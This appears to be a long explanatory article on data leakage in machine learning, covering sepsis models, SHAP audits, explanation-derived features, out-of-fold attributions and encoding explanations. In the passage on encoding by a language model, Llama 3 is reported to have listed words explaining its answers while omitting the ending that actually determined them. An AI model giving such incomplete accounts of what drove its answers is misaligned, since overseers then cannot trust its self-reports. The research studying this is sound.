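In their 2023 article, Kapoor and Narayanan gathered 22 reviews of research in 17 scientific fields and found that leakage affected 294 studies. Their latest count, from May 2024, is 648 studies in 30 fields, drawn from 41 reviews and published on Princeton University's website *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*.

They regard the original figure as a lower bound, since some errors are hidden in the code and most reviewers read only the articles. But neither figure gives the share of all machine learning research affected by leakage, because the two researchers collected reviews that had reported problems.

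Most of the reviews also cover mistakes other than leaky inputs, such as testing a model on the cases used to train it. Only seven of the 41 list illegitimate features among the faults they found. One of the seven, a review of legal research, found problems in 156 of 171 studies, which is almost a quarter of the flawed studies found across all 41 reviews.

### A sepsis model in use

Epic Systems, an American medical records company, released a sepsis model that hundreds of hospitals adopted. The model is a logistic regression whose formula the company keeps secret, and its inputs included antibiotics. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested it on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of which involved sepsis.

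They measured accuracy by the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss gives 0.5. Each patient's score was the highest that the model had produced up to a chosen moment. The researchers also applied the hospital's usual threshold for an alert:

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
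|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of suspicion were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. A conventional test that counts predictions made up to that point therefore credits the model with detecting many patients whom doctors had already identified.

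Leakage may not explain the whole drop, because an earlier cutoff also leaves the model with less data about the patient, as Kamran and colleagues recognize. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours of admission, while a typical stay without sepsis lasted more than three days. The highest score over several days will tend to exceed the highest score over a few hours, even if the model is uninformative. This could help explain how the AUROC fell below 0.5.

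Epic released a revised model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and between 0.80 and 0.90 before clinicians showed signs of suspecting it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* also reports little or no loss when counting only predictions made before clinicians ordered cultures and intravenous antibiotics. However, a cutoff at the first lactate order lowered the AUROC under one definition of sepsis.

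The revised model still raises many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. But it is clearly better than the original, which more than 100 organizations were still using in August 2025.

The definition of sepsis can create a leak. Wong and colleagues counted an infection as suspected when a patient had both a body-fluid culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. Under that definition, including antibiotic orders in a model's inputs would directly reveal part of the label.

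Neither evaluation used an explanation. The researchers needed only the model's scores, the outcomes and the times of the orders, so they could test the model without seeing its formula.

### Whether explanations expose leaks

When the leak is in one recognizable column, a feature attribution can point to it. A developer who sees "antibiotic order" at the top of a sepsis model's SHAP chart has good reason to check when the order was entered.

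*AquaSense-ICS* (Neji, Fourati and Chaari Fourati, October 2026) seems to offer strong evidence for this use. It reports an audit of the first release of the team's own water-monitoring dataset. A model that averages many decision trees predicted the dataset's label, a water-quality grade, almost perfectly. But the label was computed by applying threshold rules to eight of the input columns, so the model only had to learn those rules. The other 20 inputs were altered copies of four of those eight columns. SHAP gave these four columns and their copies 99.7% of the total importance, and Neji and colleagues conclude that explanations can be used to audit a dataset.

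However, every one of the 28 inputs either defined the label or was a copy of a column that did, so together they would have received 100% of the importance whatever the model had learned. The 99.7% shows only that the model relied much more on four of the label-defining columns and their copies than on the other four. The ranking of the columns was a more useful clue. Air temperature and its copies came first, with 50.1% of the importance, although air temperature is weak evidence of whether water is clean. Somebody who knew the subject could have become suspicious without knowing how the label had been made.

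The same audit shows that a column with a low importance score can still leak the target. Four chlorine and turbidity columns also defined the label, but together they received only 0.3% of the importance. After the researchers removed the copies and trained a new model, a slightly different version of SHAP gave those four columns between 15% and 20%.

SHAP also could not show a leak that came from the random split rather than from any column. The sensors took a reading every second or two, so a random split put nearly identical readings in the training and test data. The researchers exposed the leak by changing the split. On a corrected release with only real measurements, the model's macro-F1 (a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, with a maximum of 1) was 0.976 with a random split and 0.341 when they trained it on earlier readings and tested it on later ones.

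An attribution can also give some importance to noise. Benymon (2026), in *Does Lifestyle Information Improve Hypertension Prediction?*, shuffled lifestyle answers among people in an American health survey and retrained five models. The shuffled columns still received 5.3% of the total SHAP importance, compared with 11.3% for the real ones. A developer who checks low-scoring features for leaks will therefore find many that are only noise.

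How a feature is recorded also affects how important it appears. If a hospital records each antibiotic in its own column, the importance of antibiotics may be spread over dozens of small scores. Hwang and colleagues add up the scores of all the columns that encode one feature, such as race, before judging its influence. This works only if the analyst knows which columns belong together.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the harder case in which the user doesn't know what to look for. They added artificial signals to images, such as a small tag, a stripe or a blurred background, and trained models that demonstrably relied on them. They then explained the models using feature attributions, scores for human-chosen concepts, and lists of the most influential training examples. None of the three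 methods was reliable when the user did not already suspect the signal. Blur was especially hard to find because it has no location for a saliency map to highlight. Attributions also sometimes pointed to a signal that the model did not use.

The artificial signals were more like the scanner mark than an antibiotic order, so the result applies most directly to shortcuts in images. Shortcuts that appear as named columns in a table are easier to recognize. In both cases, though, an explanation that shows nothing suspicious is poor evidence that a model has no leak.

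### How features made from explanations leak

Some developers use explanation-derived features, which are computed from explanations of one model and used as inputs to a second. SHAP scores are convenient for this because they express age, income and blood pressure on the same scale, by how much each one changes the prediction.

Published uses of explanations as features differ in their risk of leakage. Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2020), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, used SHAP values as input to a detector of images altered to fool a classifier. The detector predicts whether an image was altered, not what it shows, so any training labels the classifier memorized don't directly reveal the answer. Such a detector still needs test images that are new to both models. If only the unaltered images came from the classifier's training data, the detector could learn to recognize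 that training data instead of unaltered images.

In *Post Hoc Explanations of Language Models Can Improve Language Models* (2023), Krishna, Ma and colleagues used a small model's attributions to pick out important words in a few worked examples, then put those examples in a large language model's prompt. They computed the attributions for the correct answer. This didn't leak the test answers, because the worked examples already showed their own answers and the test questions had no attributions.

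In other designs, using attributions for the correct answer would cause a serious leak. A classifier with two classes has a set of SHAP scores for each class, and one set is the negative of the other. Suppose a credit model gives above-average age a score of +0.1 toward "default" and −0.1 toward "repay". An analyst builds a table for a second model and records each past borrower's score toward the actual outcome. Older borrowers who defaulted get +0.1, and those who repaid get −0.1. The second model can then predict the outcome from the sign, even if age has no real connection with default. A new applicant's outcome is unknown, so the analyst can't tell which set of scores to use. Analysts can avoid the leak by always using scores for the same class.

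A leaky input to the first model can also reach the second. Suppose a sepsis model outputs 1 only when a patient has both a fever and an antibiotic order, and that each occurs independently in half of all patients. A developer who notices the leak deletes the antibiotic column and its SHAP score, but keeps the score for fever. The model has the same form as the two-feature example that introduced SHAP, so a patient with both a fever and an order has a fever score of 0.375. For a patient with a fever but no order, the score is

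$$\tfrac12(0.5-0.25)+\tfrac12(0-0)=0.125.$$

The fever score reveals whether a doctor ordered antibiotics. The developer has to remove the antibiotics column before training the first model, because deleting it afterwards leaves its influence in the other scores.

The simplest way to create a leak is to compute the attributions from a model trained on the same cases. Explanations can also leak in other ways, including through which features they select.

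### A perfect score on coin flips

Suppose a dataset has 100 people, each with a few meaningless measurements and a label decided by a coin toss. Fifty labels are 1 and fifty are 0. The measurements can't predict the next toss, so without leakage no method can average better than 50% accuracy.

The first model memorizes the data. Given one of the 100 people, it finds the matching record and outputs that person's label. Because SHAP scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, each person's scores add up to

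$$\sum_i\phi_i = y-0.5,$$

where *y* is the person's label. The total is +0.5 for everyone whose label is 1 and −0.5 for everyone whose label is 0. Individual scores can look quite irregular, as in these invented cases:

| Person | Label | Score of first feature | Score of second feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | −0.70 | 0.20 | −0.5 |
| C | 1 | −0.15 | 0.65 | 0.5 |
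| D (new) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.5 |

Now a developer trains a second model on the scores and checks it by cross-validation. This procedure divides the cases into groups, called folds, and tests the model on each fold after training it on the others. A linear model learns to add up the scores and predict 1 whenever the total is positive, which gives 100% accuracy in every fold.

The developer tested the second model only on cases held out from its training, as is usual. But the first model had been trained on those cases and their labels, so the scores contained information about the labels. Cross-validation didn't prevent this leakage because it began only after the first model had been trained.

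Over many new people, the second model's accuracy falls to 50%. For person D, for example, the first model finds the most similar record it has memorized and outputs that record's label, which happens to be 1. D's scores therefore add up to +0.5 and the second model predicts 1, but the coin had come up 0.

Real models seldom memorize everything, and real labels are usually partly predictable. Suppose a first model is right about 95% of its training cases and 75% of new ones. A second model that adds up the first model's attributions can score about 95% in cross-validation but only about 75% in use. The size of the leak depends on how much better the first model does on its training cases than on new ones, which a developer can easily measure.

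A very large improvement from explanation-derived features is also suspicious for a more general reason. If the first model was trained on other people, its attributions for a new person are calculated from that person's features and add no new facts about them. The attributions may make the same facts easier for the second model to learn from. They can also carry over patterns the first model learned from its training data, which helps if that dataset was larger. Otherwise there is little reason to expect a large gain.

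### Computing attributions out of fold

The remedy is to explain each case with a model that did not train on it. These are called out-of-fold attributions. To get an honest estimate of accuracy as well, the developer needs nested cross-validation, in which one round of cross-validation takes place inside another:

1. Divide all the cases into outer folds and set one of them aside for testing.
2. Divide the remaining cases into inner folds. For each inner fold, train the first model on the other inner folds and compute attributions for the cases left out.
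3. Train the second model on these attributions.
4. Retrain the first model on everything outside the test fold, use it to compute attributions for the test fold, and measure the second model's accuracy there.
5. Repeat with each outer fold as the test fold.

On the coin flips, this gives an accuracy of about 50%, as it should. With five outer and five inner folds, the developer has to train the first model 30 times, which may take too much compute for a large network. To use less compute, the developer can split the data once into three parts, for training the first model, training the second, and testing.

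Skipping the outer folds to save time, and cross-validating the second model on out-of-fold attributions, can bring the leak back. Suppose that 50 of the 100 labels are 1, and that the first model learns nothing from the coin flips and always outputs the average label of its training cases. The developer leaves out one person at a time. If that person's label is 1, then 49 of the other 99 labels are 1, and the model outputs 49/99 (about 0.495). If the label is 0, the model outputs 50/99 (about 0.505), so the output reveals the label.

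All the SHAP scores are zero in this case because the model ignores every feature. But SHAP software also reports the model's average output, and a developer might include it as another column. The second model then learns that a slightly lower average means a label of 1, and it scores 100% again. With an outer test fold, the average is the same for everyone in the fold, so it doesn't reveal anyone's label.

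Claudia Perlich, who co-wrote *Leakage in data mining*, described this kind of reversal with Grzegorz Świrszcz in *On Cross-Validation and Stacking*. They warned that a second model trained on out-of-fold predictions can seem almost perfect on random data. Perlich discussed both papers on the podcast Data Skeptic.

The same rule applies to every step that learns from data, such as filling in missing values or choosing a model's settings. In the hypertension study, Benymon fitted all such preprocessing inside the training folds. He used one layer of cross-validation instead of a nested search, and looked at the test data once before tuning the models and once afterwards. He reports this and accepts that the final test was not fully independent. He computed SHAP values only to interpret finished models, so they could not leak into the predictions.

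Out-of-fold attributions also have drawbacks. Each inner fold has its own version of the first model, and these versions may split attribution differently between strongly correlated features. The second model then trains on columns whose meaning changes from fold to fold, which makes it less accurate and harder to interpret.

Out-of-fold computation doesn't help if the folds aren't independent. Records of the same patient should go into the same fold, and a model meant to predict the future should be trained on earlier cases and tested on later ones. Out-of-fold computation also doesn't prevent leaks from attributions computed toward the true class or from a first model that received antibiotic orders as input, because those leaks don't depend on which cases the first model memorized.

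### Rationales written by people who know the answer

Written explanations leak the outcome when their author knew it. A doctor who summarizes a case after the diagnosis tends to mention the findings that support it and leave out false leads. A judge writing a judgment already knows who won. A model given such a text may seem to predict the diagnosis or the verdict, but the text will not exist when a new case begins.

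Datasets for training language models to explain themselves also have target leakage. In e-SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, people saw whether the first sentence implied or contradicted the second and then wrote why. Their wording often reveals the answer. A reader who sees only the explanation "a man can't be asleep while he is running" can tell that the two sentences contradict each other.

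Leakage also makes explanations hard to evaluate. Researchers sometimes judge an explanation by how well it helps an observer predict a model's answer, which resembles the simulatability tests that Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended. An explanation that states the answer would pass easily. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed a score that corrects for this.

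They ask an observer to predict the model's answer three times: from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If the observer gets it right from the explanation alone, they class the explanation as leaking. Within each class they calculate the gain *G*, which is the observer's accuracy with both sources minus the accuracy with the input alone. The final score gives the two classes equal weight:

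$$\text{LAS}=\tfrac12\left(G_{\text{leaking}}+G_{\text{nonleaking}}\right).$$

An invented example shows the effect of the adjustment:

| | Leaking explanations | Nonleaking explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 80 | 20 |
| Accuracy from input alone | 70% | 65% |
| Accuracy from input and explanation | 95% | 60% |
| Gain | 25 points | −5 points |

The ordinary average gain is 19 points, mostly because leaking explanations are so common. The adjusted score is only 10. It stays above zero because Hase and colleagues include explanations that leak, since a good explanation may make the answer obvious for legitimate reasons.

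A language model stood in for human observers, which made it practical to score many explanations, and two experiments with people checked this choice. Explanations generated by one of the tested methods scored about as well as explanations written by humans. The score measures whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer. It can't show that the explanation describes how the model reached that answer, because a persuasive false reason can also help an observer guess correctly.

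Sorting explanations into two classes is also crude, because an explanation can hint at the answer without making it certain. *REV* (2023), by Chen, Brahman and colleagues, instead estimates how much new information a rationale adds beyond a sentence that just combines the question with its answer. *RORA* (2024), by Jiang, Lu and colleagues, trains the evaluator not to rely on wording that a small model could use to guess the label. Both methods make it harder for an empty rationale to score well, but their results depend on the language model used as the evaluator.

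These scores evaluate explanations, but they do not make it safe to use a rationale as an input to a predictive model. To do that safely, the hospital has to know when each note was written and exclude any that a doctor wrote or revised after learning the diagnosis.

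## Explanations that reveal the label by what they select

An explanation can predict a label well even when the features it shows have nothing to do with that label. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Have We Learned to Explain?* with L2X, a method that learns to pick out the most important features of each case. They applied it to images of handwritten digits and let it keep one pixel per image. The pixel was often black background, yet a second network could identify the digit from the pixel's position with 96% accuracy.

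L2X trains two networks together. A selector receives the whole image and chooses which pixels to keep. A predictor receives only those pixels, with the rest blanked out, and predicts the digit. The selector is supposed to learn which pixels are informative. But because it receives the whole image, it can classify the digit itself and encode the answer in the positions of the pixels it keeps, such as one position for a 3 and another for a 7. The predictor learns this code during joint training.

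Jethani and colleagues prove that selecting a single feature is enough to encode the label if the features fully determine the label and there are at least as many features as classes. Digit images meet the second condition, with 784 pixels and ten classes. If training also penalizes each additional selected feature, this encoding is the best solution, so better training makes it more likely.

To expose such codes, the researchers trained a separate predictor on random selections of pixels, so that it learns what the pixel values imply about the digit but can't learn the selector's code. They call this test EVAL-X. They also built REAL-X, a method whose selector has to work with a predictor trained in this way. INVASE, an older method, trains both networks together, as L2X does.

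| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Random guessing would score about 10%. L2X kept only one pixel because, for each method, the researchers chose the setting that kept the fewest pixels while staying within 5% of the accuracy of a network that used the whole image. This is a natural way to look for a short explanation, and here it favored encoding the label in the choice of pixel.

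On chest x-rays, L2X's accuracy at recognizing an enlarged heart fell from 75% to 54% under EVAL-X, in a dataset where about half the hearts were enlarged. Two radiologists also ranked four methods on 50 x-rays by whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and L2X came last with 3.57.

A jointly trained selector can also leave out features that determine which other features matter. The researchers' example is predicting death in patients with chest pain. An abnormal level of troponin, a sign of heart injury, makes a heart scan informative, while a normal level may make a chest x-ray more useful. The selector can show the heart scan for one patient and the chest x-ray for another without ever showing troponin, because the choice of image reveals whether troponin was abnormal.

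### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a single definition that covers both problems. Let *S* be the set of features that an explanation displays, *x_S* their values and *Y* the label. Let *E_S* = 1 mean that the method selected exactly this set. The explanation is *encoding* if, for selections that actually occur,

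$$P(Y\mid x_S,\;E_S=1)\neq P(Y\mid x_S).$$

Statistically, the label and the selection are dependent even after accounting for the displayed values. Unlike target leakage in training data, this dependence can occur when every input is legitimate and known at the time of prediction.

Suppose *a*, *b* and *c* are three fair coin flips, each recorded as 0 or 1. The label equals *a* if *c* is 1 and *b* if *c* is 0, except that one label in ten is flipped. An explanation method checks *c*, then shows only *a* if *c* is 1 and only *b* if *c* is 0.

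Say it displays *a* = 1. For someone who knows only the value of *a*, there is an even chance that the label copied *a* and an even chance that it copied *b*, which is unrelated to *a*. The probability that the label is 1 is therefore

$$P(Y=1\mid a=1)=\tfrac12(0.9)+\tfrac12(0.5)=0.7.$$

But the method displays *a* only when *c* is 1, and in those cases the probability is 0.9. The extra 20 percentage points come from *c*, which the explanation never shows. A reader could easily conclude that *c* is irrelevant, although changing it can change both the label and the explanation.

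Displaying *c* with the copied bit would solve the problem. The displayed values would then justify the full 90%, and the selection would add no information because anyone who sees *c* can work out which bit the method had to show. Puli and colleagues call this property of non-encoding explanations "what you see is what you get".

An explanation that always displays the same features can't encode the label in its selection, because the selection never varies. Random variation in the selection doesn't encode the label either, if the randomness is unrelated to the label. An explanation can only encode the label if its selection depends on hidden inputs that help predict the label.

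In one of the paper's medical examples, a method displays a patient's height when the full record points to pneumonia and hair color when it points to a cold. Neither feature is a symptom, but the choice between them predicts the diagnosis as well as the full record does. Encoding can also be harder to spot. A method that looks for the word most typical of a bad review might use the rest of the text to establish that the reviewer disliked the film, then select "terrible" from a remark about the reviewer's day.

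### Scores that miss encoding

Researchers often compare explanation methods by measuring how much predictive information the selected features contain. Puli and colleagues used the three-bit example to show that several such scores can reward encoding.

ROAR hides the selected features, trains a new model on what remains, and gives the best score when the new model does no better than guessing. In the example, hiding the copied bit leaves *c* and the bit that the label did not copy. The label cannot be predicted from these two, so the encoding explanation gets a perfect score. In Puli and colleagues' analysis, another score, FRESH, fails for the same reason.

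EVAL-X does better because it considers only the displayed values. The version they analyze averages the logarithm of the probability that those values give to the true label. A perfect score is 0, and a coin toss scores ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The encoding explanation scores

$$0.9\ln 0.7+0.1\ln 0.3\approx-0.44.$$

They prove that the explanation with the highest possible EVAL-X score never encodes. In the example, that explanation displays both *c* and the copied bit. But if explanations may contain only one feature, it is ruled out and the encoding explanation scores highest.

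Their own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty:

$$\text{STRIPE-X}=\text{EVAL-X}-\alpha\, I(E_S;Y\mid x_S).$$

The term *I* is the mutual information between the selection and the label, or how much knowing the selection reduces uncertainty about the label once the values are known. It is zero for any explanation that doesn't encode. With the weight they used, α = 20, the formulas give:

| Features displayed | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
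|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* and the copied bit | No | Perfect | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| The copied bit only | Yes | Perfect | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always *a* | No | Lower | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always *c* | No | Lower | −0.69 | −0.69 |

An explanation that doesn't encode cannot have a STRIPE-X score below that of guessing, which is −0.69 here. A lower score is therefore a warning sign even without another score to compare it with.

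EVAL-X is easier to game when researchers report accuracy instead of log probability, as the 2021 paper did for digits. Someone who sees only *a* = 1 would guess that the label is 1, and would be right 90% of the time, because the method displays *a* only when the label was copied from it. By this measure, the encoding explanation ties with the best one. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), which Lipton co-wrote, exploits this kind of weakness with movie reviews. Its explanations consist of words statistically associated with a classifier's predicted label, chosen without examining how the classifier used them. Ten words were enough for an EVAL-X accuracy of 83.7%, too high for the test to flag them.

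Puli and colleagues also tested REAL-X, which Ranganath had helped to develop as a remedy. They built images from a colored panel and two animal photographs, and the color determined which photograph set the label. When they limited REAL-X to one of the image's four patches, it always selected the photograph that set the label and never the color. EVAL-X scored this kind of explanation higher (−0.41) than one that always showed the same photograph (−0.61). STRIPE-X ranked the two the other way around and gave the encoding explanation −0.87.

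The limit on explanation length contributed to this failure. In the 2021 experiments on artificial data, REAL-X penalized extra features but had no fixed maximum, and it always selected the feature that determined which others mattered. L2X was limited to four or five features and selected that feature in 24% to 62% of cases. REAL-X prevents arbitrary codes like the single pixel, but it can still encode the label when an explanation has to be very short.

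STRIPE-X relies on estimated probabilities. If the model estimating them mistakes a meaningless feature for proof of a label, an explanation made of noise can get a perfect EVAL-X score. Users must also use judgment to set the weight α. If it is too small, some encoding explanations still score well, but if it is too large, a small estimation error can ruin a good explanation's score.

### Encoding by a language model

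Puli and colleagues then looked for encoding in explanations written by Llama 3, a language model released in 2024. They generated 10,000 short reviews, each with one adjective for the writer's day and another for a movie. Some reviews ended with "that is it" and others with "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". The ending played the same role as *c* in the three-bit example.

The researchers asked the model whether each review of the movie was positive or negative, and which words explained its answer. For a review that called the day "resplendent" and the movie "hollow", the model selected only "hollow". When the ending instead made "resplendent" describe the movie, the model selected only "resplendent". In more than 70% of the reviews, it selected the adjective that described the movie but left out the ending, which determined which adjective that was. The STRIPE-X score for the five most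 common selections was −2.78, far below the −0.69 that guessing would score.

The authors conclude that the model encoded even though the prompt told it to include all the words it had looked at. But the prompt also asked for as few words as possible. A person given both requests might leave out the ending too, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would respond to a clear request for completeness. It does show that a sensible-looking list of words can omit something that controlled the answer. The authors add that developers sometimes train smaller models on explanations from larger ones, and that a small model trained on such lists could learn to ignore the ending.

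### Selecting features without leaks

A different approach is to make leakage impossible from the start. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, prove that a selection method has no leakage exactly when the chance of selecting a set *S* depends only on the values inside that set:

$$P(\text{select }S\mid x_S)=P(\text{select }S\mid x,Y).$$

This is stricter than ruling out encoding, because the selection also must not reveal anything about hidden features, even ones unrelated to the label. In the paper's example, the label is the sum of two bits. A selector can reveal which of the four combinations occurred by varying which bit it shows and showing neither when both are 0. Across the four combinations, it displays only three of the eight bit values.

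Their method, sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR), meets the condition by revealing features in stages:

1. Start with every feature hidden.
2. Decide whether to stop, using only the features revealed so far.
3. If not stopping, use those same features to choose what to reveal next, and never hide it again.
4. After stopping, make the prediction from the revealed features.

In the three-bit example, the method could reveal *c* first and then, depending on its value, *a* or *b*. A doctor might similarly order a troponin test before deciding which scan to request, and the order of the steps is part of the explanation.

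The first feature has to be chosen without using any of the case's values, because none have been revealed yet. Oosterhuis and colleagues show that this is unavoidable when every combination of feature values can occur, so a one-feature explanation then can't be tailored to the individual without leaking. A lender trying to give each applicant the single most important reason for a decision could face this problem, although real financial records don't contain every possible combination.

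The researchers tested for leakage with ten binary features and a label calculated from them. Because they knew all 1,024 possible inputs, they could closely estimate the best accuracy achievable without leakage for any number of displayed features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and a fourth method, TabNet, all exceeded that accuracy, which is possible only with leakage. TabNet predicted the label perfectly with two features. SUWR came close to the leakage-free limit without exceeding it.

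Avoiding leakage did not make SUWR less accurate on new data. In three artificial tasks where one feature determined which others mattered, SUWR always selected that feature. Its AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.90, slightly above the best of the other methods each time. Oosterhuis and colleagues suggest that leakage makes the other methods more likely to overfit, or learn accidental patterns in the training data. On pictures of clothing, SUWR was more accurate using six small patches than a method that used the same ten patches for every picture. On pictures of digits, its advantage over a fixed selection nearly disappeared when more than 30 pixels were used.

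SUWR can be slow for inputs with many features because it runs its selector again at every step. It also makes its own predictions, so it doesn't explain a black box that a hospital already uses. A developer could train it to imitate that black box, but it would then be a surrogate model, with the problems that Rudin describes. Users can be sure which features SUWR used, but the part that turns those features into a prediction may be a neural network that nobody can interpret.

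*Hide&Seek* (2026) again trains the selector and predictor together, but replaces hidden features with sampled values instead of blanks. The idealized form of this method rules out leakage, and the experiments cover credit defaults and gene activity as well as digits. On the animal images, REAL-X's selections revealed the missing color even though its predictor had no chance to learn a code. That failure is a reason to test the selections themselves too.

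### Explanations for one class at a time

SHAP, LIME and many saliency maps require someone to choose which class to explain, and this choice can leak the label. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, call a method class-dependent if its scores *e*(*x*, *c*) for a case *x* can change with the class *c*. If an analyst explains the true label and shows only the highest-scoring features, the explanation leaves out evidence against that label.

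They illustrate this with a hospital discharge note that says a patient "denies chest pain". The full note might imply a 55% chance that the patient will be readmitted within a month. An explanation of the outcome "readmitted" could show "chest pain" but omit "denies", making the chance appear to be 80%.

The paper proves three results about such explanations. Here *x_e* stands for the displayed features and *ŷ* for the class with the highest predicted probability.

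1. If the method uses the true label, the displayed features can predict that label better on average than all the features together:
$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log P(Y\mid x_{e(x,Y)})\bigr]>\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log P(Y\mid x)\bigr].$$
2. If the method uses only the features, this can never happen:
$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log P(Y\mid x_{e(x)})\bigr]\le\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log P(Y\mid x)\bigr].$$
3. If the method explains the predicted class, it can still make that class look too likely in some cases:
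$$P(\hat y\mid x_{e(x,\hat y)})>P(\hat y\mid x).$$

The proof of the first result uses a label whose probability of being 1 is the average of the constant 0.5 and a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose the random number is 0.1 but the label turns out to be 1. Given both numbers, the probability of this label is 0.3. A method with access to the label can hide the random number and show only the constant, which makes the probability appear to be 0.5. When the random number supports the label, the method shows it, and the probability stays the same. The label therefore always looks at least as likely as it is given both numbers, and sometimes more likely.

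Using the predicted class avoids this leak because the prediction is calculated from the features, but individual explanations can still mislead. In the paper's example for the third result, one class is certain if the first of two binary features is 1 and the second is 0, and has a 50% chance otherwise. The method displays the first feature whenever it is 1. If both features are 1, the true chance is 50%, but the chance given only the first feature is 75%. The paper raises the concern that a doctor starting a shift may have time to read only the highlighted passages of a patient's notes. If the model predicts death with a probability of 52%, the highlights may leave out the evidence for survival, even though the model gives survival a 48% chance.

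The second result doesn't rule out encoding. In the three-bit example, the method never uses the label. Its explanation predicts the label no better than all three bits together, but still better than the displayed bit's value does alone.

### SHAP-KL and the evidence for it

The 2023 paper's remedy is to look for features that reproduce the model's whole set of probabilities instead of supporting one class. Jethani and colleagues call such methods distribution-aware. Their version of SHAP, called SHAP-KL, keeps the Shapley formula but changes the value of a coalition *S* to

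$$v(S)=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P(Y\mid x)\,\|\,P(Y\mid x_S)\bigr).$$

*D*_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. In the discharge note, the features that suggest 80% instead of 55% have a value of −0.16. Adding "denies" restores the correct 55% and raises the value to 0, which increases the word's score. Ordinary SHAP would count the same step as a drop of 25 percentage points in the predicted probability of readmission, and could leave "denies" off a list of top features.

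The researchers compared ten methods, seven of them class-dependent and three distribution-aware, on three medical tasks: detecting a heart conduction fault from electrocardiograms, grading diabetic eye disease from retinal images, and predicting readmission from discharge notes. For each method, an evaluator similar to EVAL-X predicted the outcome repeatedly, starting with no features and adding the highest-scoring ones first until it had them all.

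On all three tasks, when the class-dependent methods explained the true label, many of them let the evaluator predict better from some of the features than from all of them. An imperfect evaluator could produce the same pattern, so SHAP-KL and its faster version, FastSHAP-KL, serve as a check because they can't leak the label in this way. These two methods exceeded the full-feature score only occasionally and by less, so the researchers attribute most of the effect to leakage.

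The results were mixed when the class-dependent methods explained the predicted class, as they would have to for a new patient. The table gives the average log probability of the true outcome over all amounts of displayed information. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Method | Heart traces | Retinal images | Discharge notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP-KL | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
| FastSHAP-KL | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
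| REAL-X | −0.068 | −1.879 | Training failed |
| GradCAM | −0.069 | −1.988 | Not applicable |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.128 | −1.443 | −0.635 |
| LIME | −0.095 | −1.594 | −0.614 |
| SHAP-S | −0.095 | −1.623 | −0.614 |

SHAP-S is a class-dependent form of SHAP that uses the evaluator to handle hidden features. It tied with LIME for first place on the discharge notes, but their lead over SHAP-KL was within the margin of error, and giving both labels equal probability would have scored −0.693. REAL-X finished just ahead of GradCAM for first place on the heart traces but came ninth out of ten on the retinal images, where FastSHAP-KL had a clear lead. Giving the five disease grades equal probability would have scored −1.609 on the retinal images, better than half of the methods. These low scores may be because the evaluator was trained on mostly normal images, while the test set contained equal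 numbers of each grade.

On a set of everyday photographs, SHAP-KL scored −1.008 and SHAP-S scored −1.461, where higher is better. Jethani and colleagues conclude that distribution-aware methods are the right choice when an analysis uses true labels. For predicted labels, they advise developers to test several methods on their own model rather than recommending one in general.

Jethani and colleagues also defend class-dependent explanations when every case is explained for the same class. A chemist may want to know which parts of a molecule make it more likely to stop a bacterium from growing. Explaining "stops growth" for every molecule does not reveal which ones succeeded, because the choice of class never varies. SHAP-KL would be less useful here, since its scores show how much a feature helps recover the probabilities but not whether it raises or lowers the chance of success. Jethani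 and colleagues leave open how best to evaluate explanations of this kind.

For predictions about individual people, they recommend looking at the explanations for every class, but admit that this may be too much work for users. When there are only two classes, their SHAP scores mirror each other, so a chart showing both positive and negative scores contains both explanations. The word "denies" would still appear in that chart.

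## Whether interpretable models lose accuracy

The usual objection to interpretable models is that they are less accurate than black boxes. DARPA's 2016 call for proposals illustrated this trade-off with a chart of accuracy against interpretability. Rudin calls the chart fictional because it isn't based on data and its axes have no units.

Rudin claims that with structured data and meaningful features, there is often no significant difference in accuracy between complex classifiers and much simpler ones, once developers have prepared the data properly. Structured (or tabular) data fit in a table with one row per case and one column per feature. Age and income are meaningful features, unlike the brightness of a single pixel. She does not claim that simple models are always as accurate, and she accepts that deep learning has a large advantage on photographs.

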